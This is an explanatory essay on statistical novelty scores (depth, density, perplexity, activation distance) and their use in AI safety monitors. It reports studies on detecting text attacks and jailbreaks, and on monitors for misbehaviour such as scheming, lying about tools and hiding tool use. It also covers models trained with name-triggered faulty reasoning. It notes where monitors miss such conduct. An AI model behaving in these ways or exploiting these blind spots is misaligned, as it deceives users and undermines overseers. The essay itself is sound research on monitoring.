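The eight points on the circle have mean (0, 0), a variance of 0.5 in each coordinate and no correlation, so M² is twice the squared distance from the centre. The centre query scores 1, each reference point scores 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, and the edge query scores 1/(1 + 2.42) = 0.29.

A few bad examples can distort the mean and covariance. When Mozharovskyi and Valla used only 25 reference items, four of them faulty, these four stretched the estimated spread so much that they all passed as normal. Projection depth caught all four. It uses medians instead of means and scores a query by the direction in which it is most extreme. But finding that direction is slow, and researchers have to approximate it when there are many coordinates.

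### Averaging over random cuts

Two other depths avoid the search for the worst direction by taking an average. Integrated rank-weighted depth averages over all cuts through the query, keeping the smaller share of the data each time. It can be estimated in three steps:

1. Draw a random direction and project the query and the reference points onto it, which places them all on a line.
2. Find the share of reference points on each side of the query, and keep the smaller share.
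3. Repeat with many directions and average the results.

Halfspace mass (Chen, Ting and colleagues, 2015, *Half-space mass*) starts with the same projection but places the cut at random within the range of the projected data. The score is the share of the data on the query's side, averaged over many such cuts.

Sampling random directions works for estimating an average but not a minimum, because the sample may miss the single direction that sets the minimum. Each result in step 2 lies between 0 and 0.5, so averaging over 1,000 random directions gives a standard error of at most 0.008, regardless of the number of dimensions. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of directions, points and coordinates.

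The table compares these depths on the circle, with nearest-neighbour distance for contrast. A high depth means familiar, whereas a high distance means new.

| Query | Nearest-neighbour distance | Halfspace depth | Mahalanobis depth | Rank-weighted depth | Halfspace mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Reference point (1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
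| Edge (1.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Very far away | very large | 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0.5 |

Halfspace mass levels off near 0.5 for distant queries. Such a query is already beyond all the data in almost every direction, so moving it farther hardly changes which side of the cuts it is on. Chen and colleagues' method has a setting that spreads the cuts over a wider range, so that the score levels off farther from the data.

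Rank-weighted depth can score an outlier as central when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the data are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100 in one coordinate and 1 in the other, and a query lies 10 units from the centre along the narrow coordinate. The query is ten standard deviations out, and its Mahalanobis depth is 0.01. But projections onto most random directions depend mainly on the wide coordinate, where the query is central, so its rank-weighted depth is about 0.41, higher than the 0.25 or so of a typical data point. *A Pseudo-Metric between Probability Distributions based on Depth-Trimmed Regions* (2021) uses a version that corrects for uneven spread, but the correction again requires the covariance matrix, which has about 295,000 separate entries to estimate for vectors with 768 coordinates.

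### Tests on text classifiers

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, tested whether rank-weighted depth can detect text from an unfamiliar dataset. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative (the IMDB and SST2 datasets), newsgroup posts by topic (20 Newsgroups) or questions by type (TREC). Texts from other datasets, such as image captions, counted as out-of-distribution. To score a text, they averaged the vectors that the model's layers produced for it, then computed the depth of that average among training texts of the predicted class.

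The measure of success was AUROC, here the chance that a score ranks a random out-of-distribution text as more novel than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Rank-weighted depth averaged 0.970 over 1,440 combinations of model, dataset and training run. Mahalanobis distance on the last layer, the previous standard, averaged 0.938. Two baselines that used only the classifier's outputs averaged about 0.90.

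The depth function alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the last layer, Mahalanobis distance scored slightly higher than rank-weighted depth (0.938 against 0.926). When the researchers averaged the layers, depth rose to 0.970 and Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.812. The result also varied by dataset. Mahalanobis distance did better on TREC, and on SST2 the depth-based detector flagged 31% of ordinary texts when its threshold was strict enough to catch 95% of the out-of-distribution ones.

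In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) used halfspace mass for a problem closer to safety, detecting attacks on text classifiers. They tested nine automated attacks, which swap, delete or insert words or characters to change a classifier's answer while keeping the meaning of the text similar. The classifiers were versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on SST2, IMDB or AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The detector used 10,000 random directions and again compared each text with training texts of the predicted class.

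On the last layer, halfspace mass had an AUROC of 0.920 for BERT and 0.934 for RoBERTa, against 0.888 and 0.899 for Mahalanobis distance. Scoring texts by their improbability under the language model GPT-2 gave 0.761 and 0.777. Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on the logits, the classifier's raw scores for each class, with 0.901 and 0.900. At a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks, its false-alarm rate on the logits was close to that of halfspace mass for BERT (32.3% against 32.1%) and about three percentage points higher for RoBERTa. A developer who had to choose a threshold would therefore have gained less from depth than the AUROC suggests.

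The test also can't show whether halfspace mass predicts failure. The researchers compared unaltered texts only with altered texts that had changed the classifier's answer, so the score may have detected the alterations themselves, such as odd spellings and rare synonyms. To separate failure from alteration, they would also have needed altered texts that the classifier still got right.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they used small classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A chat model doesn't predict a class that could be used to choose which training examples to compare a prompt with. Depth does not seem to have been tested in a comparable way on a current large language model. In the nearest recent work, *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of each next token as a classification.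 This allows other out-of-distribution scores to be adapted to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and the paper reports strong accuracy on reasoning tasks. But hallucinating is a different failure from complying with a harmful request, so the result doesn't show that such scores would work for refusals.

### A hole in the middle

Every depth in the table gives its highest score to the centre query, which has no data within a distance of 1. This happens because the score must never rise as a point moves straight away from the deepest point, which Mozharovskyi and Valla list as a standard requirement for a depth. The requirement makes sense if the data have one central mass, but if they form a ring or two separate clusters, a depth scores the empty space in the middle as the most familiar.

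Safety-training data could easily have such a gap. If plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests form two clusters, an ambiguous request halfway between them would score as more familiar than the examples in either. In high dimensions, even a single cluster usually has an empty middle, for the same reason that most of a ball's volume is near its surface.

One remedy is to compute depth separately for each class, as both text studies did. This works if each class is a compact cluster, but it requires labels, and if the classifier picks the wrong class, the query is scored against the wrong data. It also doesn't help when there is a hole within a class. If all eight points on the circle belonged to one class, the query at the centre would still get the top score.

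Local depths count only data near the query. *Local Half-Region Depth for Functional Data* (2015) describes a 2011 version that counts only the points in a slab of limited width on one side of a cut, instead of all the points on that side. On the circle, with slabs 0.3 wide, the centre query's depth falls from 0.5 to 0, the same as the edge query's, because in some directions its slab contains no reference point. With slabs 1 wide, the centre query's depth is 0.5 again. The result therefore depends on the chosen width. *The GLD-plot* (2021) also notes that local depths are not depths in the strict sense.

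Another option is to fix the share of the data that the neighbourhood contains, instead of its width. *Local depth-based classification of directional data* (2026) shows that, for data compared by angle, such a neighbourhood consists of the query's nearest neighbours. But this neighbourhood expands until it has enough points. All eight points on the circle are equally near the centre, so it would include all of them, and the centre query's halfspace depth among them would still be 0.5.

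*Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) changes the distance instead. It uses lens depth, which is the share of pairs of reference points for which the query is no farther from either point than the two points are from each other. With straight-line distance, the centre query meets this condition for 20 of the 28 pairs on the circle. The paper replaces straight-line distance with a version of Fermat distance, which is the smallest total over all routes that hop from one data point to the next. Each hop adds its length raised to a power, such as 7, so long jumps across empty space add heavily to the total.

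On the circle, a hop between neighbouring points adds about 0.15 to the distance, and no two points are more than four hops apart, so the distance between them is at most 0.62. Any hop from the centre adds 1. The centre query therefore fails the condition for every pair and scores 0, while the edge query scores 0.21. Unlike the depths in the table, this depth ranks the centre query as newer than the edge query, as nearest-neighbour distance does.

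The remedy takes a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. One of the safety-training datasets that Kumar and colleagues used has 43,452 examples, so each query requires checking about 944 million pairs. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the computation by replacing the examples in each class with a smaller number of cluster centres and by using networks whose vectors had only 25 coordinates.

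In tests on image classifiers, their method achieved an AUROC of 0.971 at distinguishing handwritten digits from the clothing pictures used in training, against 0.942 for Mahalanobis distance. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it scored 0.936. Distance to the k-th nearest training example, measured in the same vectors, scored 0.926 and requires computing only one distance per example.

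## Density: scoring how probable an input is

Under a density score, a query is new if a model of the reference set gives it low probability per unit of volume. Distance and depth depend on where a query lies among the reference points, while density estimates how often new data would appear near the query if the reference set kept growing. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using density as a safeguard for neural networks by fitting a density model to the training inputs and withholding the network's predictions where the density is too low.

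One of the simplest density models, a kernel density estimate, puts a small Gaussian bump on each reference point and averages the bumps. In two dimensions, with N reference points and bumps of width h,

p(q) = (1/N) × Σ exp(−‖q − x_i‖² / 2h²) / (2πh²).

A cruder model fits a single Gaussian to the whole reference set. The table applies both to the eight points on the circle.

| Model of the eight points | Density at the centre query | Density at the edge query | Newer query |
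|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, width 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.22 | Centre |
| Kernel, width 1 | 0.097 | 0.070 | Edge |
| Single Gaussian | 0.32 | 0.095 | Edge |

With bumps of width 0.3, the estimated density at the centre query is about 1/30 of that at the edge query, which reverses the ranking from the convex hull and most depths. With bumps of width 1, the hole in the ring fills up and the centre query has the higher density. The single Gaussian always ranks queries as Mahalanobis distance does, because its log density is a constant minus M²/2. Whether a query has low density therefore depends on the density model.

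### The most probable point can be one that never occurs

Even the correct density can be misleading in high dimensions. Take a standard Gaussian in d = 1,000 dimensions, with log density

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2.

At the origin the last term is 0. For a typical sample, ‖x‖² is close to 1,000, so the last term is about −500. The log density at the origin is therefore about 500 nats higher (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm), so the density there is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the origin. They lie about 31.6 from it, give or take 0.7, and the chance that one lands within half that distance is below 10⁻¹³⁸.

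Probability equals density times volume, and as with the 100-dimensional ball, hardly any of the volume is near the centre.

Samples fall mostly in what information theory calls the typical set, the points whose surprise, −log p(x), is close to its average over the distribution. For this Gaussian, the typical set is a thin shell of radius 31.6. The surprise of a random sample has a standard deviation of about 22 nats. A density score would rank the origin as the most familiar point, even though its surprise is about 22 standard deviations below average.

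### Density depends on the coordinates

Changing the coordinates can also change which point is densest. If an invertible function f stretches the space around a point, the same probability spreads over more volume and the density falls. In one dimension,

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|.

Let f be the variable's cumulative distribution function, which maps each value to the share of the distribution below it. Its slope f′(x) is the density at x, so the right-hand side is 1 everywhere. For a standard Gaussian variable, the density at 0 is 90 times the density at 3. The function maps these values to 0.5 and 0.9987, where the densities are equal, even though the mapping loses no information.

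Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build a general argument on this formula. They start from a principle: given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether something is an anomaly should not depend on which of two equivalent descriptions we use. A photograph shows the same object whether a computer stores it as raw pixels or in some other lossless format. Density violates the principle, and they prove how badly:

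- In any number of dimensions, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density uniform. Every point then has the same density, and every point also passes a test for membership of the typical set.
- For practically any scoring of the points, some invertible change of coordinates makes the density equal to that score. Stretching a single coordinate is enough.
- In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. Converting the data to a standard Gaussian, as some models do, therefore doesn't settle which points are anomalous.

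In another example, which requires no exotic transformation, they generated pixels of which about one in a thousand was white and nearly all the rest were shades of black. The blacks covered 1,000 times as much of the colour space as the whites, so white and black pixels had the same density. A viewer would see the white pixels as obvious outliers, but a density score cannot distinguish them from the black ones.

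The argument shows that accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that a density model will identify anomalies; that requires a further assumption about the coordinates. Density may still work well in a representation chosen for the purpose, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that practitioners rarely choose inputs that make it fail. One could also reject their principle, since it would also rule out nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis depth. If the choice of space is part of what "new" means, a score that changes with the space isn't flawed, but whoever uses it has to justify the space.

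A ratio of two densities does satisfy the principle, because stretching the space divides both by the same factor. But choosing the second density amounts to guessing what the anomalies look like.

### House numbers that looked more familiar than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found these problems in practice in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained generative models, which learn a probability distribution over images and can draw new images from it. They compared the density the models gave to ordinary test images with the density they gave to images from other datasets. The main model, Glow, uses an invertible function to convert each image into a point in a Gaussian distribution, so the image's exact density follows from a many-dimensional version of the formula above.

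The scores here measure surprise in bits per coordinate, and a lower score means a more probable image. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 bits on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 on pictures of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. Over an image's 3,072 coordinates, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. A model trained on clothing pictures also assigned higher probability to images from another dataset, averaging 1.833 bits on handwritten digits and 2.958 on clothing. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not fix it. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 photographs.

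Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. The house numbers are therefore closer to the centre, where the density is higher, as it is near the origin in the Gaussian example. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits, and making any image greyer raised its likelihood. The derivation is approximate and covers a simplified version of Glow, but it correctly predicted the direction of the error.

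Other researchers reached similar explanations. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always got the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to get the lowest. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) interprets likelihood as compressibility, so a model may compress another dataset better than the one it was trained on. A low density score would then partly reflect how hard the image is to compress, which has little to do with the reference set.

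### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

If simplicity inflates likelihood, one remedy is to subtract the part due to simplicity. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this with a second model, trained on copies of the training data in which they had replaced some symbols at random, usually 10% to 20%. The damage destroys meaningful patterns but leaves general statistics, such as the amount of empty background. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

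log p(x) − log p_background(x).

In the clothing model, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, which explains why thin digits on a black background received such high likelihoods. Plain likelihood detected the digits with an AUROC of 0.089, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The ratio raised this to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, it raised AUROC from 0.095 to 0.930.

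Ren and colleagues' third test was harder and more realistic. They trained a model on DNA fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, then tried to detect fragments from classes discovered after 2016. The confounding statistic was the share of the letters G and C. The ratio raised AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. In all three tests they also adjusted the method's settings on another foreign dataset, which a developer can't do for a kind of input nobody has thought of.

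The typical set suggests a different repair, which is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test:

1. Average the surprise, −log p(x), over the training data.
2. Average it over a batch of new inputs.
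3. Flag the batch if the two averages differ, in either direction, by more than they do for 99% of same-sized batches of ordinary held-out data.

With the CIFAR-10 model and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. But it fails when new inputs have likelihoods similar to those of the training data. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same likelihoods as faces, so no threshold could separate them. With a different model, trained on images of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of typeset letters, even with 25 images per batch.

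Batches are also of limited use to a monitor that must judge one prompt at a time. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied the typicality test to single images with a newer kind of generative model and reported significant gains. However, its foreign data were house numbers and two artificial image sets, which are easy to tell from photographs.

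Researchers still disagree about what caused the original failure. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some attribute it to the typical set, some to errors in the fitted density, and others to low-level features that dominate the likelihood and are similar across datasets. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the proposed repairs all reduce an input to one or a few numbers derived from its overall likelihood. Inputs that are otherwise different can have the same numbers, as the faces and photographs did.

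### Perplexity

A language model is already a density model of text, since it gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole prompt. Perplexity converts the result into an average per token:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i, given the tokens before it)].

A perplexity of k means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among k equally likely tokens at each step, as *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Llama 2 7B's training loss of about 1.75 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.8.

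Averaging over tokens is necessary because each extra token lowers the total probability. An odd prompt of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 50 has a total log-probability of about −78, while an ordinary prompt of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 5 has a total of about −1,609. Scoring by the total would make the ordinary prompt seem far newer just because it is longer.

But averaging also dilutes what makes a request unusual, so a rare request can look more ordinary than a common one with typos. Suppose only one request in a million is about a certain subject. Naming that subject adds about 14 nats to the prompt's total negative log-probability, and the rest of the prompt can be fluent, predictable English. In a prompt of 100 tokens, those 14 nats raise perplexity by about 15%. Ten typos that add 5 nats each would raise it by about 65%.

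An unusual prompt can also score as probable. Users rarely send a prompt that repeats one word a thousand times, the textual counterpart of a single-colour image. Yet after a few repetitions the model predicts each new one almost with certainty, and perplexity approaches its minimum of 1. An encyclopedia article pasted in without a question is also a strange request, even though its text is probable.

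When style and length vary little, perplexity can reflect content. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) used it to score the novelty of more than two million research papers, all published after the models' training data ended. Rewording the same idea moved the score by less than half a standard deviation. Prompts to a chat model vary much more than scientific prose, from a single misspelled word to a pasted legal contract, so rewording could change their scores more.

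Text partly avoids the problem with coordinates, because a sequence of tokens has an actual probability, which doesn't change when the space is stretched. Le Lan and Dinh point out that some choices are still arbitrary, such as how to divide text into tokens or which language to write in. Two prompts with the same meaning can have very different probabilities.

For safety training, perplexity also uses the wrong reference set, since it mostly reflects pretraining text. A likelihood ratio might be a better measure. A developer could train one small language model on safety-training prompts and another on prompts in general, then compare the log-probabilities they give to a new prompt. Typos and rare words that lower both log-probabilities equally would cancel out. However, a model trained on a few tens of thousands of prompts might learn their wording better than what they ask for.

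### How well perplexity predicts errors

The perplexity of the prompt measures how unusual the question is, and that of the model's response measures how confident the model was. Neither reliably predicts errors once the input distribution shifts.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested response perplexity as a novelty score on a model trained to summarise BBC news. The score's AUROC was 0.909 for Reddit stories but 0.424 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, which it rated as less novel, on average, than the BBC's own. For a translation model, the AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine test sets. Distances between internal representations, which the next section covers, did much better on most of these sets.

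They also asked people to rate the summaries. Lower perplexity correlated with better ratings on BBC articles (a rank correlation of 0.256, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation fell to 0.068 on casual dialogues, which were unlike the training data. Perplexity was therefore least informative about quality on the unfamiliar inputs, where a warning would have been most useful. The models are old, but later work found a reason to expect the same result from newer ones.

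Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that a confident model must make some errors that barely affect its perplexity. Their proof covers a wide class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Suppose a model that reliably copies strings of zeros is given a long string of zeros that ends in a single one. If the string is long enough, the final digit hardly affects the model's predictions, so it copies all zeros and gets that digit wrong. Log-perplexity averages the limited penalty for this error over the whole string, so it approaches zero as the string gets longer. Experiments with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, showed the same trend with more noise.

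An agent can make an error as small as a single wrong digit, such as running a long script that is correct except for one file path. In a separate experiment, Veličković and colleagues followed a model through training and found that distribution shift was a key cause of perplexity favouring a less accurate version of the model over a more accurate one.

Prompt perplexity has better support. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) first checked that perplexity reflects familiarity. For OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3 with public training data, a statement's perplexity was highly correlated with how often its word sequences occurred in that data. They then tested whether true and false statements remained distinguishable in the internal activations of ten models as the statements became stranger. They altered the statements, for example by adding typos or using Yoda's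 word order, and trained small classifiers to tell true from false using the activations.

The classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. With typos, stray punctuation and odd word order, AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. It declined in every model family and dataset tested, though much more steeply in some than in others. The decline was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the full set.

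These results concern the average perplexity of whole sets of altered statements, so they don't show how well perplexity would pick out the individual statements that a model gets wrong. The relationship also didn't hold across subjects. Small alterations sharply damaged the distinction between true and false for questions about US history, which had low perplexity, but did less damage for electrical engineering, which had higher perplexity.

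Perplexity failed more clearly as a warning sign for translation into French or Spanish. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, but it damaged the distinction between true and false more than the other changes did. The models had seen plenty of French and Spanish in pretraining, so a monitor based on perplexity would have given no warning. If safety training used mostly English examples, such a monitor could miss a dangerous request in French for the same reason.

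## Distance in a model's internal representations

Under representation-based scores, a query is new if the activations it produces inside the model lie far from those of the reference set. Translating a question into French may change these activations, even though it barely changes the question's perplexity.

### From activations to a score

At each of its layers, a language model computes a vector for every token in the prompt. A developer can turn these vectors into a novelty score in five steps:

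1. Choose a layer, and either one token position or an average over several tokens.
2. Run every reference example through the model and store the resulting vector.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of the stored vectors, or keep all of them for a nearest-neighbour search.
4. Run the query through the model and find the Mahalanobis distance of its vector from the mean, or the distance to the nearest stored vector.
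5. Flag the query if the distance is above a threshold, such as the one that only 1% of ordinary held-out examples exceed.

There is no standard choice of layer or token. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system for blocking unsafe prompts, averages the vectors of all tokens at the second-to-last layer. It stores separate means for safe and unsafe training prompts and measures a new prompt's distance to the nearer one. *LPDS* (2026), which scores mathematical reasoning, averages over the model's response at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Averaging can dilute the effect of a few unusual words in a long text, as it does with perplexity. Using only the last token avoids this. In most language models, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt.

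The method worked well on small text classifiers. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort requests to a digital assistant into 150 kinds, then tried to detect requests that fit none of them. Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's confidence. The detector still wrongly accepted some requests close in meaning to a known kind, such as a request to read a text message when the known kinds included sending one.

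### The circle in two feature spaces

The differences the score can reflect depend on what the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned only how far each point lies from the origin. It represents all eight points on the circle as the number 1, the edge query as 1.1 and the centre query as 0. The queries' nearest-neighbour distances are then 0.1 and 1, as in the original plane.

Another model has learned only the angle. It represents the edge query as 0 degrees, the same as the reference point (1, 0), so the edge query's distance is 0. A query at (1,000, 0) would also have a distance of 0. The centre query has no angle, but many programming languages return 0 for it, which would make its distance 0 too, the same as for an exact copy of a training point.

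If the right answer depends only on the angle, the model will handle the edge query correctly even though it ignores the radius. But all eight training points have radius 1, so the training data cannot show whether the radius matters. If it does, the model may get the edge query wrong, and the score will not indicate this risk.

The radius model has a different problem with Mahalanobis distance. Its reference points have zero variance, so in practice programmers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, the edge query is 32 standard deviations from the mean and the centre query is 316. A feature that hardly varies in the reference set can therefore dominate the score, even if its variation is only noise.

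*SCARCE* (2026) reports this problem in Llama Guard, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. To help find more failures, the study measured Mahalanobis distance from the average of known ones. It first reduced the activations to 64 dimensions, but 56 of these had so little real variation that the added constant dominated. The distance was almost useless, with effect sizes between −0.14 and 0.19 standard deviations, although the same kind of score had performed best in the study's image experiment.

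### Missing features and irrelevant ones

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that better distance formulas cannot fix these scores. One reason is that training doesn't reward a classifier for learning features its task doesn't require. The researchers trained a small network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

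To measure how much information a network's features were missing, the paper trained a linear classifier on them to tell familiar from unfamiliar images. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would not have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. The classifier still made errors on difficult image sets. Its AUROC was more than 0.05 below the perfect score of 1, even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale image data. The paper calls this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more of the images.

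The other reason is that variation in irrelevant features can hide a difference in a useful one. If the features are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary query averages d, the number of features, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose a new kind of query differs from ordinary ones only by a shift of five standard deviations along one direction, which adds 25 to the squared distance on average. With 32 features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is about 8, so the shift stands out and the AUROC is about 0.96. With 768 features, the standard deviation is about 39, and the AUROC falls to about 0.67 because the distance now includes noise from 767 directions in which the new query is ordinary, instead of 31.

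A developer who knew which directions mattered could ignore the rest. In a test on four image networks, keeping only the 32 to 256 directions that best detected a particular unfamiliar dataset raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, directions chosen to detect one dataset made detection of others worse. The best distance formula therefore depends on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

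They also found that describing the familiar data more accurately can make detection worse. For one network, they gradually replaced the measured covariance with equal spread in every direction, which turns Mahalanobis distance into straight-line distance from the nearest class mean. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved, even though the fit to the familiar data got worse.

Training a network with examples of "anything else" helps it reject new kinds of input only if those inputs resemble the examples. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of neither. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

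These arguments apply most directly to classifiers with a few labels. Predicting text from across the internet should require a language model to represent far more distinctions. It must distinguish cats from dogs, and probably a request for a crime novel from a request for help with a crime. The remaining questions are whether its activations separate the cases that matter for safety, and whether a distance over thousands of activations gives those differences enough weight.

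### Tests on safety monitors and "quirky" models

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested distance scores on kinds of AI misbehaviour unfamiliar to the monitors in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Existing monitors have already been trained on many kinds of harm, so the researchers fine-tuned their own language models to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, using 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of harm. They then measured the Mahalanobis distance between each new conversation's final-layer activations and the distribution of activations from safe training conversations, and added a multiple of this distance to the monitor's score.

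The table gives the share of bad conversations that a monitor based on Gemma 2 9B caught, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe ones.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Monitor alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get past safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
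| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |

On average, the share caught rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. The paper's averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, also include the kind of harm the monitor was trained on. The improvement was consistent, but the combined score still missed more than 90% of the conversations in three of the seven categories, all of which involved tools or code.

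Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger monitor to find out why. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and attempts to control the user fell along the same line, so their distance from the familiar data was small. The researchers suggest that training can collapse distinctions it doesn't require, as happened with the cats and dogs.

The distance also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the monitor alone flagged none. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced that share to 7.6% without reducing the average share of misbehaviour caught. A developer who notices this kind of false alarm can therefore correct it with a few examples. But those examples widen the estimated spread in the direction of Swahili, which probably makes harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar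 too.

Like the halfspace-mass study of text attacks, the experiment included no inputs that were unfamiliar in the same ways but that the model handled well, so it can't show whether misbehaviour becomes more likely as distance increases.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to testing for the failure itself. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. Detectors trained on activations from easy questions with names from the first group then had to identify faulty reasoning on harder questions with new names from both groups.

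The researchers tried many features and scores, including Mahalanobis distance at each layer and a nearest-neighbour method that compares how sparse the data are around the query and around its neighbours. No detector worked across all models and tasks. For Llama, the average AUROC was below 0.8 on every task except arithmetic, and often close to 0.5. Detection was generally easier in an earlier version with only one name for each kind of behaviour, which suggests that those detectors had partly recognised the name instead of the faulty reasoning. In a research update, EleutherAI, the group behind the project, called the results discouraging because Llama had clearly learned some of the faulty behaviour that the detectors missed.

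### A bound on error after a shift

These experiments measured how well distance works on particular datasets. A theorem from the study of domain adaptation, which concerns models trained on one distribution and used on another, gives conditions under which a small distance guarantees a small error. As before, R_P is a model's average error on the training distribution and R_Q its average error in deployment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any rule h in a given class of yes-or-no rules,

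R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D + λ.

Here h might be a model's rule for whether to refuse, and the terms on the right are:

- **R_P(h)**, the rule's error on the old distribution.
- **D**, a divergence between the old and new inputs. For any two rules in the class, compare how often they disagree on old inputs with how often they disagree on new ones. D is the largest difference that any pair can produce, and it lies between 0 and 1.
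- **λ**, the error of the best joint rule. This is the smallest total that any single rule in the class can achieve when its errors on the old and new distributions are added together.

The proof uses the best joint rule, h*. On new inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. They disagree at most D more often on new inputs than on old ones, by the definition of D. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on new inputs is therefore at most R_P(h) + D + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on old and new inputs.

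Researchers can estimate D without knowing the right answers, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of each, D is at least 1 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8, provided that the classifier's decisions match the disagreements between some pair of rules in the class. For a model that fails on 2% of ordinary harmful requests, the bound guarantees at best that it fails on no more than 82% of the new ones. With finite samples, the bound also includes a term for sampling error. Jailbreaks are often easy to tell from ordinary requests, so the guarantee may be useless for them. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a model could refuse every jailbreak even if D were 1.

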